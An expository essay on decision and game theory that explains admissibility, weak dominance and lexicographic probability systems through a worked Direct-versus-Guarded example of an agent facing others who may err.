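# Lexicographic probabilities and admissibility as a basis for robust decisions among other learning agents

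## Games, beliefs and weakly dominated actions

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Its best-known results concern agents who reason well and expect others to do the same. Real agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, often don't reason that well, especially while they are still learning. Two ideas from the theory bear on how to act among them. *Admissibility* requires that an agent never take an action when some alternative does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. A *lexicographic probability system* is a ranked list of beliefs. The agent acts on the first belief and turns to the next only to break ties. An agent that combines the two can expect others to act sensibly and still take some care in case they do not. It is hard to say how much that care is worth when errors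 are common and not merely conceivable.

### The vocabulary of games

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does in every situation it may face. If everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is an action. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome of all the players' strategies is for one player, by that player's own standards. Players may also choose between actions at random, for example by tossing a coin, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

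A player seldom knows what the others will do, so it needs a belief: a probability for each opponent strategy. (With several opponents, "opponent strategy" stands for one strategy from each of them.) The expected utility of a strategy $s$ is then its average payoff, weighted by those probabilities:

$$U(s)=\sum_t p(t)\,u(s,t)$$

Here $t$ ranges over the opponent strategies, $p(t)$ is the probability that the belief assigns to $t$, and $u(s,t)$ is the payoff from playing $s$ against $t$. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected utility given the belief. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

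A player can also compare strategies without any belief at all. One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays more against every opponent strategy. It weakly dominates the other if it pays at least as much against every opponent strategy and more against at least one. An action is admissible if nothing weakly dominates it. The formal version in *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) adds a reference to a set $T$ of opponent strategies. A mixed strategy $\sigma'$ weakly dominates $\sigma$ with respect to $T$ when

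$$u(\sigma',\tau)\ge u(\sigma,\tau)\ \text{for all }\tau\in T \quad\text{and}\quad u(\sigma',\tau)>u(\sigma,\tau)\ \text{for some }\tau\in T.$$

A mixed strategy can weakly dominate an action that no single action dominates. Suppose the opponent plays Left or Right. Action A yields a payoff of 10 against Left and 0 against Right, B yields 0 and 10, and C yields 5 and 4. Neither A nor B dominates C, but choosing between A and B by a fair coin toss yields 5 on average against either move, so the coin toss weakly dominates C.

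An agent that maximises expected utility never plays a strictly dominated strategy, but it may play a weakly dominated one. A strictly dominated strategy has a lower payoff than the dominating strategy against every opponent strategy, so its expected payoff is lower under any belief. A weakly dominated strategy can tie with the dominating strategy against some opponent strategies. If the agent puts all its probability on those, the two expected payoffs are equal and the agent has no reason to prefer the dominating strategy.

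### Direct and Guarded

A small example makes the failure concrete. An agent deals with another agent, which will either Comply or Err. The first agent can act in a Direct or a Guarded way, with these payoffs to itself:

| | Other agent complies | Other agent errs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 |
| Guarded | 10 | 6 |

Suppose also that the other agent does better by complying, whatever the first agent does, so that Err is a mistake by the other agent's own standards. Direct is like handing over a job with no fallback. Guarded adds a fallback that makes no difference unless something goes wrong.

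Guarded weakly dominates Direct because it gives the same payoff against Comply and 6 more against Err. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to Err. Direct has an expected payoff of $10(1-p)$ and Guarded has $10(1-p)+6p = 10-4p$, so the advantage of Guarded is $6p$. If $p$ is one in ten, the expected payoffs are 9 and 9.6. If $p$ is one in a thousand, they are 9.99 and 9.996, so Guarded is still slightly better. At $p=0$ both actions have an expected payoff of 10, so the agent is indifferent and may choose Direct without miscalculating. If the other agent then errs, the first agent gets 6 less than it would have with Guarded, and it had nothing to gain from taking that risk.

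Nash equilibrium does not exclude this. Direct and Comply form a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by switching alone. Nash equilibrium is one example of a *solution concept*, a rule that separates the reasonable strategies in a game from the rest. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists as an open question which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AI systems.

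The example depends on an exact tie. If the fallback lowered the agent's payoff by even 0.01 when the other agent complied, Guarded would no longer weakly dominate Direct, and admissibility would not help the agent choose between them. This limits what admissibility can do, but exact ties are less unusual than they look, because strategies are complete plans. If two plans differ only in what the agent does after a particular event, they lead to the same actions, and so to the same payoff, whenever the event doesn't happen. A plan that responds well to the event therefore ties with one that responds poorly except where the event occurs, and a good deal of weak dominance arises this way.

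### The dilemma

The obvious fix is to forbid the agent from setting $p$ to zero. *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) starts from the standard result that a strategy is admissible if and only if it is optimal under some belief that gives every opponent strategy a positive probability. Requiring such beliefs therefore rules out exactly the inadmissible strategies. If $\sigma'$ weakly dominates $s$, any such belief gives positive probability to a case where $\sigma'$ does strictly better, and $\sigma'$ never does worse, so $s$ cannot be optimal. The converse is harder to prove. In the example, Guarded is the best response at every positive $p$ and Direct at none.

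The result requires only that *some* such belief exist. The probability of error can be arbitrarily small and need not be accurate. An agent that thinks the other errs once in a billion encounters and an agent that expects an error every other time both choose Guarded. This is convenient here but will be less so where caution has a downside.

Brandenburger and colleagues give two reasons for taking admissibility seriously in games. Weak dominance yields sharp predictions in many applied cases. Admissibility is also reasonable on its face, since it reflects the idea that a player doesn't entirely rule out any of the other players' strategies.

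The second reason creates a problem, which Brandenburger and colleagues trace to a 1992 paper by the economist Larry Samuelson. In their example, there are two players, Ann and Bob. If Bob gives positive probability to both of Ann's actions, he will play L. To be equally careful, Ann must give positive probability to his other action, R. But Ann can follow Bob's reasoning, so if she thinks he is rational, it seems that she should be certain he will play L.

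The same difficulty appears with Direct and Guarded. The agent knows that complying is better for the other agent, so if it thinks the other agent is rational, it seems that it must set $p=0$, and then it has no reason to avoid Direct. If it sets $p$ above zero, it will choose Guarded, but it seems to have given up its belief that the other agent is rational.

The agent could set $p$ very small and call the other agent "almost certainly rational", which works in this game. But it then believes in the other's rationality only approximately, and it must justify the value of $p$, because that value will affect its choice in games where caution has a downside. Ranked beliefs avoid the need for a number. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (2023) describes them as lists of conjectures in order of priority. The agent can rank Err second to Comply and still take it into account.

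### From statistics to games

Admissibility originated in the statistical decision theory of Abraham Wald, not in ideas about rational opponents. Wald, a mathematical statistician at Columbia University, studied how to act on data when the process behind the data is partly unknown. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods without knowing the proportion of defective units. Inspecting every unit would cost too much, so the decision has to be based on a random sample.

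Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treats the inspector's whole procedure as the object of choice. A decision function $\delta$ settles what to observe, when to stop and what to decide. Its risk $r(F,\delta)$ is the expected loss, including the cost of the observations, when $F$ is the true distribution. Wald calls $\delta$ admissible if no other decision function $\delta^*$ satisfies

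$$r(F,\delta^*)\le r(F,\delta)\ \text{for all }F \quad\text{and}\quad r(F,\delta^*)<r(F,\delta)\ \text{for at least one }F.$$

This is weak dominance with losses in place of payoffs. The unknown distribution stands where the opponent's strategy stands in a game.

Wald wanted to know how far a statistician could narrow the search for a good procedure before making any contestable assumption. He used the idea of a complete class, which he credits to Erich Lehmann. A set of decision functions is complete if, for any function outside it, some function inside it is uniformly better, meaning never riskier and sometimes less risky. If there is a smallest complete class, it consists of exactly the admissible functions. Wald also proved that under fairly weak conditions the Bayes solutions form a complete class, continuing work he had begun in papers such as *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible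 Decision Functions* (1947). A Bayes solution is a procedure that minimises average risk under some prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible distributions. So a statistician who distrusts priors can still confine the search to procedures that are optimal under one. Wald thought that in many problems nobody could assume that a prior existed, and he valued Bayes solutions mainly as a tool for proving other results.

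The converse fails because a Bayes solution can be inadmissible. If the prior gives zero probability to some possibilities, the procedure may do needlessly badly in exactly those cases. Choosing Direct when certain of Comply is an example. If there are finitely many possibilities and the prior gives each of them positive probability, every Bayes solution is admissible. This nearly settles the matter for the statistician, who can give unlikely distributions positive probability because nature has no reasoning to respect. The dilemma appears only when the unknown quantity is another agent's choice, because that agent's rationality gives a reason to exclude some possibilities altogether.

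Wald himself drew the connection to games by treating Nature and the experimenter as the players in a two-person game, and he defined admissible strategies for both. Luce and Raiffa (1957) then brought the notion to a much wider audience in *Games and Decisions*. A retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic* attributes the book's many citations to its role as the basic primer of the subject for at least two decades. Luce and Raiffa discuss admissibility in their chapter on two-person games of pure conflict, under the heading "Exploitation of opponent's weaknesses". The heading fits because a weakly dominated strategy may do as well as the strategy that dominates it against a flawless opponent, and do worse only when the opponent makes a mistake.

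### What "robust" could mean

An agent that copes well with other agents' errors is robust in an everyday sense, but the word covers at least three different aims. These aims coincide in the original example, where Guarded is never worse than Direct, but they diverge once caution lowers the payoff. Suppose that the fallback reduces Guarded's payoff by 1 when the other agent complies, so that Guarded yields 9 against Comply and still yields 6 against Err. Neither action now dominates the other, and both are admissible. If the probability of Err is $p$, Direct has an expected payoff of $10-10p$ and Guarded has one of $9-3p$. The two are equal when $p = 1/7$, or about 14 per cent.

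One aim is to do well against rare errors. The agent assumes that the others almost always behave sensibly, chooses the best action under that assumption, and considers possible errors only to break ties. Such an agent picks Guarded when the fallback doesn't reduce its payoff and Direct when the fallback reduces it by 1. Admissibility and ranked beliefs fit this aim most naturally.

When errors are frequent, the right choice depends on how frequent they are. If the other agent errs one time in five, Direct is worth 8 on average and the costly version of Guarded is worth 8.4. The agent that treated errors as a tie-breaker therefore chose the wrong action, even though Direct is admissible and its reasoning was valid, because it also needed an estimate of the error rate. Learning makes that rate harder to estimate, since it may fall as the other agents improve or shift as they adapt to the first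 agent's actions.

An agent can also choose the action whose lowest possible payoff is highest. The costly Guarded guarantees 6 and Direct guarantees nothing, so the agent takes Guarded and needs no probabilities to decide. Wald granted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. Luce and Raiffa report that when one of them spoke of "diabolical Mr. Nature" in a lecture to statisticians, the audience was so antagonistic that the two gave up the phrase. The statisticians had a point, and it also applies to other agents, most of whom don't intend harm when they err. If the other agent errs one time in a hundred, Direct yields 9.9 on average and the costly Guarded 8.97, so the agent that prepares for the worst gives up almost a tenth of its average payoff to protect against a rare error.

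## Lexicographic probability systems

An agent choosing between Direct and Guarded needs some way to expect compliance and still let a possible error influence its choice. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, worked out the theory of one. A lexicographic probability system, or LPS, is a finite ordered list of probability distributions over the same set of possibilities:

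$$\mu=(\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots,\mu_K)$$

In a game the possibilities are the opponent strategies. The first distribution, $\mu_1$, is the agent's primary belief and holds what it expects to happen. For each of its own strategies $s$, the agent works out one expected payoff per distribution,

$$U_k(s)=\sum_t \mu_k(t)\,u(s,t),$$

and puts the $K$ results in a vector. It then compares vectors in the way a dictionary orders words. A higher first entry wins outright, whatever comes after it. If the first entries are equal, the agent looks at the second entries, and so on down the list. It is indifferent only between strategies whose vectors agree in every place.

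Suppose the agent's first distribution puts all its probability on Comply and its second puts all of it on Err. Direct then has the vector (10, 0) and Guarded has (10, 6). The first entries tie and Guarded's second entry is higher, so the agent prefers Guarded without having to specify how probable an error is. If the fallback lowers Guarded's payoff against Comply by 1, Guarded's vector becomes (9, 6) and the agent prefers Direct because its first entry is higher, even if Guarded's payoff against Err were six million.

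Blume and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with a die that might land on a face, an edge or a corner. A gambler's first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and her second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12. One bet pays $v$ dollars if the die shows face 1. Another pays one dollar if it shows face 2 or lands on any edge. She takes the first bet if $v$ is more than 1, however slightly, and the second if $v$ is less than 1. At exactly 1, the bets are equally good under her first distribution, but she takes the second bet because it is better under her second distribution, so no value of $v$ makes her indifferent.

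### The axiom that gives way

Blume and colleagues also showed which preferences this rule corresponds to. They start from Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's standard version of expected utility theory, in which an agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a lottery over consequences to every possible state of the world. In a game, the agent's own strategies are acts and the opponent's strategies are states. If the agent's ranking satisfies five axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility under a single probability distribution. The ranking must be complete and transitive. Mixing two acts with the same third act must not reverse their order. The agent must strictly prefer some act to another, and its ranking of consequences must not depend on the state, except in states it ignores.

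The remaining axiom is the Archimedean axiom, a continuity condition. It is named after the property of ordinary numbers that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds 1. If an agent prefers act $x$ to act $y$ and $y$ to act $z$, the axiom requires it to prefer some lottery between $x$ and $z$ to $y$, provided $x$ is likely enough. The agent must also prefer $y$ to some lottery between $x$ and $z$ in which $z$ is likely enough.

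An agent with an LPS violates this. Let Idle be an action with payoff 0 in every case. The agent prefers Guarded to Direct and Direct to Idle. A lottery that yields Guarded with probability $\beta$ and Idle otherwise has the vector $(10\beta, 6\beta)$, and $10\beta$ is below 10 for every $\beta$ below 1. The agent therefore keeps Direct even if the chance of Idle is one in a trillion, because it won't accept any risk under its primary belief to gain protection against errors.

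Blume and colleagues keep the Archimedean axiom only for comparisons within a single state. Within the state where the other agent errs, the agent still weighs a payoff of 6 against payoffs of 3 and 0, but it no longer has to weigh payoffs in one state against payoffs in every other. If the other four axioms also hold, the agent behaves as if it had one utility function and an LPS, which never needs more probability distributions than there are states.

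The weakened axioms still allow states that the agent ignores, called Savage-null after Leonard Savage. For the gambler above, these are the corners, since both of her distributions give them zero probability. If she adds a third distribution that puts probability 1/8 on each of the eight corners, they are no longer null. To rule out all null states, Blume and colleagues strengthen the axiom on consequences so that the agent must rank consequences the same way in every state. Every state then has positive probability in at least one distribution on the list, a property called full support, which implies admissibility.

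Ordinary expected utility theory also guarantees admissibility if a single distribution gives every state positive probability, but Blume and colleagues consider this requirement too restrictive. It makes all odds finite, so the agent has to trade off gains in any state against gains in any other. It also rules out a player in an equilibrium where everyone plays one definite action, because such a player puts probability one on what the others do. An LPS allows that certainty in the primary belief and gives the alternatives positive probability in later beliefs, which the agent uses only to break ties.

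The agent's preferences uniquely fix $\mu_1$ but not the later distributions. Repeating a distribution, or mixing some of an earlier one into a later one, doesn't change the agent's choices. An agent with the list (Comply; Err) makes the same choices as one whose second distribution puts 99 per cent on Comply and 1 per cent on Err. With the second list, Direct has the vector (10, 9.9) and Guarded has (10, 9.96), so Guarded still wins, and the costly Guarded still loses on the first entry. The agent's choices don't depend on the 1 per cent figure, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often the other agent errs.

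### Learning what the primary belief ruled out

Ordinary conditional probability is the probability that two events both occur, divided by the probability of the one observed. If the agent gave the observed event probability zero, the division is undefined, so the agent has no updated belief to act on after such a surprise.

*Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) shows how easily this happens. Two players share the same payoffs. The first can stop, which gives each of them 1, or continue. If the first continues, the second chooses between a good move worth 2 to each and a bad move worth 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player stops and the second plans the bad move. The first stops because continuing would lead to 0. The second is certain that the first will stop, so both of its plans have an expected payoff of 1. Bayes'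 rule doesn't determine what the second player should believe if the first continues.

To condition an LPS on an event, the agent discards every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditions each of the others in the usual way, keeping their order. If the second player has the list (Stop; Continue) and the first player continues, the first distribution drops out and the second becomes the primary belief, under which the good move is worth 2 and the bad move 0. Likewise, a gambler who has all three distributions for the die and learns that it did not land on a face is left with the edges first and the corners second. Full support ensures that at least one distribution always remains. Blume and colleagues prove that the resulting list represents the agent's preferences given the event, so this updating rule is consistent with the agent's original ranking of acts.

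The agent never returns to a distribution it has discarded, because a distribution that gives zero probability to what the agent has observed also gives zero probability to any more specific event. This matters little when a game ends after one surprise, but much more when an agent observes the same opponent many times.

Even before the game starts, the second player prefers the good move, because its two plans have the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 0). Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, contrast this with sequential equilibrium, an older concept for games played in stages, in which players use their later beliefs only when events have contradicted the earlier ones. An agent with an LPS always takes the later beliefs into account, but only to break ties. A sequential equilibrium can therefore contain inadmissible strategies, while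 choices under an LPS with full support are always admissible.

### Lists that overlap

The definition allows a possibility to appear in more than one distribution. Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (2018) gives the simplest case, which has two states, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The first distribution gives each state probability 1/2, and the second gives $w_1$ probability 1. If a bet on either state pays 1, the agent prefers the bet on $w_1$, but any increase in the payoff on $w_2$ makes it switch. The agent therefore regards $w_1$ as more likely than $w_2$, but by less than any positive real number.

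When the distributions in a lexicographic probability system overlap, two events can each be infinitely more likely than a third without their union being so. Blume and colleagues use the example of a coin that may land on heads, tails or its edge, with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) in the first distribution and (1/2, 0, 1/2) in the second. Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than the edge, but "heads or tails" is not. Suppose act A pays 2 on heads, and act B pays 1 on heads and 1 on tails. Their expected payoffs are equal under the first distribution, so the second breaks the tie, and A is preferred by 1 to 1/2. If B also pays 2 on the edge, the acts still tie under the first distribution, but B is now preferred by 1.5 to 1 under the second. A payoff on the edge has reversed a preference about heads and tails, which could not happen if "heads or tails" were infinitely more likely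 than the edge.

This problem does not arise if the distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that each state has positive probability in only one of them. Blume and colleagues call such a list a lexicographic conditional probability system, and (Comply; Err) is an example. The agent's preferences then determine every distribution in the list, so the distributions cannot be blended as they can in general lists. The list can also be read naturally as a series of hypotheses. The second distribution is what the agent would believe if it learned that nothing in the support of the first had happened, and the third is what it would believe if nothing in the support of the second had happened either.

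Some games require lists of distributions whose supports overlap. In their companion paper, Blume and colleagues describe a two-player game with a single equilibrium, in which player 1 randomises evenly between two actions and player 2 randomises evenly between the first two of three. Player 1's primary belief must therefore split evenly between player 2's first two actions. If the supports are disjoint, a second distribution can cover only the third action, against which one of player 1's actions is strictly better. Player 1 would then stop randomising, which would break the equilibrium. A second distribution that mixes the third action with one of the first two keeps player 1 indifferent.

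### Petri's robustness axiom

Blume and colleagues characterised LPSs with disjoint supports using an axiom that requires the states to divide into groups, each infinitely more likely than the next. This comes close to assuming disjoint supports. Petri (2020), in *Lexicographic probabilities and robustness*, replaces the axiom with a condition called robustness, which doesn't mention supports. If an agent prefers one act to another, there must be some state in which the two acts differ and in which small changes to both payoffs leave the preference unchanged. Petri proves that the LPSs that satisfy robustness are exactly those with disjoint supports.

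Halpern's two-state agent shows how overlapping supports break the condition. It prefers the bet on $w_1$ to an equal bet on $w_2$. The bets differ in both states, and a tiny payoff change in either state can break the tie under the first distribution and reverse the choice. With disjoint supports, this can't happen in every state where the acts differ. If the third distribution decides between two acts, they must differ in some state in its support. A small payoff change in that state preserves the ties under the first two distributions, because they give it zero probability.

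The choice between Direct and Guarded satisfies Petri's axiom because it is stable in the state Err. If the payoffs there change from 0 and 6 to 0.1 and 5.9, the agent still chooses Guarded. If Guarded's payoff against Comply falls by 0.01, the agent switches to Direct, but this does not violate the axiom, which requires stability in only one state. The axiom also covers only changes in payoffs, not changes in probability such as a small shift from Comply to Err in the primary belief. An agent can therefore be robust in Petri's sense and still choose badly once errors occur with positive frequency.

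### Back to ordinary priors

One can turn an LPS into an ordinary prior by giving each distribution a weight. For a list of three, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 0 and 1, the prior is

$$r\,\square\,\mu=(1-r_1)\,\mu_1+r_1\big[(1-r_2)\,\mu_2+r_2\,\mu_3\big],$$

and longer lists nest in the same way. If both weights are 0.01, the three distributions count for 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. As the weights shrink towards zero, the second distribution becomes negligible beside the first, and the third becomes negligible beside the second.

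In the companion paper, Blume and colleagues prove that this mixture reproduces the lexicographic ranking. For any finite set of acts, there is a sequence of weights going to zero along which one act has a higher expected payoff than another exactly when the LPS ranks it higher. Conversely, they prove that any sequence of priors over finitely many states has a subsequence with this nested form for some LPS. Game theorists have long modelled mistakes as trembles, errors whose probability they let shrink to zero, so an LPS and a sequence of trembles are two ways of representing the same thing.

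Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, applies LPSs to the design of auctions and similar schemes. He uses a stronger version of the result, derived from work by George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A strategy is optimal under an LPS if and only if it eventually beats every strategy that is not. This means that for any such rival and any sequence of weights that goes to zero, the optimal strategy has the higher expected payoff under the mixed prior from some point in the sequence onwards.

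The cut-off comes last in that statement, after the rival and the sequence, and the theorem puts no number on it. A number is available for any particular pair of strategies, from a step in Blume and colleagues' proof. Let $B$ be the advantage of the better strategy under the distribution that decides between them, and let $W$ be the difference in payoffs in the state where that strategy compares worst. The ranking is safe if the weight $r$ passed on to the later distributions satisfies

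$$(1-r)B+rW>0.$$

For Direct against the costly Guarded, $B$ is 1 and $W$ is −6, so $r$ must be below 1/7, the same break-even error rate as before. If the fallback reduces the payoff by only 0.01, the bound falls to about one in 600. An agent that follows its LPS and chooses Direct is then right only if errors are rarer than that, and the agent cannot determine from its LPS whether they are.

With infinitely many rivals there may be no cut-off. Suppose adding the fallback lowers the first payoff by $c$, and the agent can choose any $c$ greater than zero. Direct has the vector (10, 0) and each guarded version has $(10-c, 6)$, so Direct is optimal under the LPS. Direct also beats each guarded version once the error rate is below $c/(c+6)$. But at any fixed positive error rate, a guarded version with a small enough $c$ beats Direct. Blume and colleagues restrict their theorem to finite sets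 of acts, and Kambhampati notes that with infinitely many options an admissible one need not be optimal under any prior with full support.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Instead of taking a limit, one can let the error probability be an infinitesimal, a number $\varepsilon$ that is greater than zero and smaller than every positive real number. There are number systems that contain such numbers and obey the usual rules of arithmetic. If Err has probability $\varepsilon$, Direct has an expected payoff of $10-10\varepsilon$, Guarded $10-4\varepsilon$ and the costly Guarded $9-3\varepsilon$. Guarded beats Direct, and Direct beats the costly Guarded, as under the LPS. Ordinary conditional probability also works again, because the agent never divides by zero.

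Halpern made the correspondence precise by counting two representations of belief as equivalent if they rank all real-valued payoffs in the same order. When there are finitely many states, every LPS has an equivalent infinitesimal probability, and every infinitesimal probability has an equivalent LPS. An LPS can be converted by giving its successive distributions weights of roughly 1, $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2$ and so on. The ranking is the same whichever infinitesimal is chosen for $\varepsilon$.

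With infinitely many states, each LPS still has an infinitesimal counterpart, but some infinitesimal probabilities have no equivalent LPS. Halpern's example is a whole number drawn at random, with every number equally likely. Each number can have the same infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$. In an LPS, some distribution in the list would have to give every number the same positive real probability, which is impossible because the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. Another of Halpern's examples shows that an equivalent LPS can be missing even if probabilities are required to add up properly over infinite collections of events.

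This problem can arise even in games with finitely many actions, because a theory of what players believe about each other's beliefs has to cover an infinite set of possible beliefs. Results from such a theory can depend on the choice of representation.

### Conditional probability as the starting point

A different tradition, which goes back to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, doesn't derive conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. It takes them as given. A complete conditional probability system assigns a distribution $P(\cdot\mid E)$ to every non-empty event $E$, including events that the agent thought had no chance of happening. What ties the distributions together is the chain rule: if $A$ lies within $B$ and $B$ within $C$, then

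$$P(A\mid C)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B\mid C).$$

Every LPS with full support yields such a system. To find the probabilities given $E$, take the first distribution in the list that gives $E$ positive probability and condition it on $E$. With finitely many states and disjoint supports, one can also recover the list from the system, so the two are equivalent. Hammond proves this equivalence along with two others. For infinitely many states, Halpern credits the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the corresponding result, which requires probabilities to add up over infinite collections of events. Without that requirement, the random whole number is again a counterexample.

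The equivalence does not cover overlapping lists, even when there are only two states. A conditional system cannot express that $w_1$ is more likely than $w_2$ by less than any positive real number, because it would have to give each state probability 1/2, which makes them equally likely.

An agent may use the two representations differently even where they carry the same information. An agent who consults $P(\cdot\mid E)$ only after observing $E$ is indifferent between Direct and Guarded beforehand, because the prior assigns probability 1 to Comply. Blume and colleagues point out that preferences based on conditional systems, as the economist Roger Myerson developed them, do not satisfy admissibility. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (2026) describes a theory that starts from conditional systems and partly closes this gap. It allows for "implausible" events, which have zero prior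 probability but can influence the agent's choice in advance in some circumstances. According to its main theorem, this is the smallest departure from expected utility that lets an observer infer the agent's beliefs after such events.

### Independent errors by two opponents

If the agent faces two opponents and thinks their errors are unrelated, in ordinary probability theory it can find the chance that both err by multiplying their individual chances of error. An LPS has no single number for each chance, so independence can be defined in several distinct ways.

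The weakest version of independence requires only that the primary belief treat the opponents as independent. This restricts beliefs very little, because an agent certain that both will comply satisfies it even if, under its second distribution, whenever one errs the other does too. A stronger version, an axiom on preferences in Blume and colleagues, rules this case out by requiring the agent to rank bets on the second opponent the same way whatever it learns about the first. The strongest version requires an equivalent infinitesimal probability in which the joint probabilities are products. The three versions coincide under ordinary expected utility, but with lexicographic probabilities each is strictly weaker than the next. Blume and colleagues report an example of Myerson's that satisfies the preference axiom although no product of infinitesimal probabilities represents it.

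An example of Halpern's, put in terms of two opponents, shows what an agent's choices cannot reveal. Each opponent errs with probability $\varepsilon$, and two agents differ over the chance that both err:

| | First agent's belief | Second agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Neither errs | $1-2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$ | $1-2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^3$ |
| Only the first errs | $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^3$ |
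| Only the second errs | $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon-\varepsilon^3$ |
| Both err | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^3$ |

The first agent treats the errors as independent, since $\varepsilon\times\varepsilon=\varepsilon^2$. The second considers a double error infinitely less likely than independence implies. Both agents have the same LPS, so they rank every pair of actions the same way. Its first level is the case with no errors, its second is a single error by either opponent, and its third is a double error.

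Halpern therefore also considers an approximate notion, on which learning one event may change the probability of another only by an infinitesimal. Equivalent representations always agree on whether this holds. Another of his examples shows why it must hold for conditional probabilities too. Suppose the first opponent has two possible errors, which are equally likely at first, but one becomes twice as likely as the other once the second opponent has erred. Each opponent's action, taken singly, is approximately independent of the other's, because every error keeps an infinitesimal probability. But an agent that must prepare for one of the two errors has a reason to prepare differently once it sees the second opponent err.

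If beliefs about each of two opponents are given by the list (Comply; Err), the two lists do not determine a joint list, because they leave open whether the first opponent's error is as likely as the second's, infinitely more likely or infinitely less likely. Assigning each error an infinitesimal probability settles this. If both errors have probability $\varepsilon$, the outcomes with a single error share a level in the joint list. If the first opponent's error has probability $\varepsilon$ and the second's has $\varepsilon^2$, the first opponent's error comes earlier. Hammond concludes that separate beliefs about independent events determine the joint belief only if their probabilities come from a number system that contains infinitesimals.

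## What considering every opponent strategy achieves

An agent with a full-support LPS never chooses a weakly dominated action. To see why, suppose the agent finds action $s$ optimal although $\sigma'$, which may be a mixed strategy, weakly dominates it. Since $\sigma'$ pays at least as much as $s$ against every opponent strategy, and each entry in a payoff vector is an average of such payoffs,

$$U_k(\sigma')\ge U_k(s)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

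$\sigma'$ also does strictly better than $s$ against some opponent strategy $t^*$. Full support means that some distribution $\mu_j$ in the list gives $t^*$ positive probability, so $U_j(\sigma')>U_j(s)$. The two vectors therefore differ, and $\sigma'$ has the higher entry wherever they do. The agent prefers $\sigma'$, so $s$ is not optimal. This holds even if $\sigma'$ is mixed and the agent cannot randomise, because the vector for $\sigma'$ is an average of the vectors for the actions it mixes, so at least one of those actions must rank above $s$.

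The proof requires only that $t^*$ appear somewhere in the list, no matter how far down or with what probability. This makes the guarantee easy to obtain, but the guarantee doesn't show how well the agent has prepared for $t^*$.

### The converse in finite games

In a finite game, every admissible action is a best response to some ordinary prior that gives all opponent strategies positive probability. The underlying geometry comes from a 1953 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell, and David Pearce proved the version for games in 1984.

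Suppose the agent can also make a spot check, which yields 9.7 against Comply and 3 against Err, compared with 10 and 0 for Direct and 9 and 6 for Guarded. Nothing dominates the spot check, and it is the best response when the probability of an error is between 1/11 and 7/37, or roughly 9 to 19 per cent. If it yielded only 9.4 against Comply, it would never be a best response. Neither Direct nor Guarded would dominate it alone, but playing Direct 40 per cent of the time and Guarded 60 per cent would, because that mixture yields 9.4 against Comply and 3.6 against Err.

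Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove the general result by constructing such a mixture. Take an action $s$ that is not a best response to any full-support prior. For each prior, write down how much the expected payoff of each rival action $a_i$ exceeds that of $s$. Every such list contains a positive number, since otherwise $s$ would be a best response. Together the lists form a convex set that never meets the region where all entries are zero or negative. A flat boundary, called a separating hyperplane, therefore fits between the two. Its coefficients supply weights $\lambda_i$ that are never negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

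$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,[U(a_i)-U(s)]\ge 0$$

for every full-support prior, with a strict inequality for at least one. A mixed strategy that plays each $a_i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ weakly dominates $s$.

The textbook separation theorem does not guarantee the strict inequality, and without it the mixture might only give the same payoffs as $s$. Cheng and Börgers use a stronger theorem from Peter Fishburn's work of the 1970s, and they write out its proof in an online appendix to a later version of the paper (Cheng and Börgers 2025).

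### What the list adds

A single full-support prior is an LPS with one entry. In a finite game, then, an action is admissible exactly when it is a best response to some full-support prior, and exactly when an agent with some full-support LPS could choose it. An agent that makes one choice and only wants to avoid dominated actions can use an ordinary full-support prior.

Unlike an ordinary prior with full support, the list lets an agent treat errors as infinitely unlikely while still considering them. An agent whose ordinary prior puts the chance of an error at one in a thousand will accept a payoff about 0.006 lower against Comply in exchange for the fallback, while an agent with the list (Comply; Err) will accept no reduction. Whether that is wise depends on how often the other agent errs, which full support does not specify.

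In a finite game, an action is optimal under some full-support LPS with primary belief $\mu_1$ if and only if it is admissible and a best response to $\mu_1$. The proof above shows the "only if" direction. For the converse, suppose $s$ is admissible and a best response to $\mu_1$. Because $s$ is admissible, it is a best response to some full-support prior $\nu$, so it is optimal under the two-entry LPS $(\mu_1,\nu)$.

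So the agent could do without the list by finding its best responses to what it expects and discarding the inadmissible ones. At least one action always survives. Cheng and Börgers prove that, if no two actions have identical payoffs, the smallest set containing a best response to every belief consists of the actions that no mixture of the others weakly dominates or duplicates. But often several actions survive. If two fallbacks protect against different kinds of error, both may be admissible, and the agent then needs to know which error to treat as more likely.

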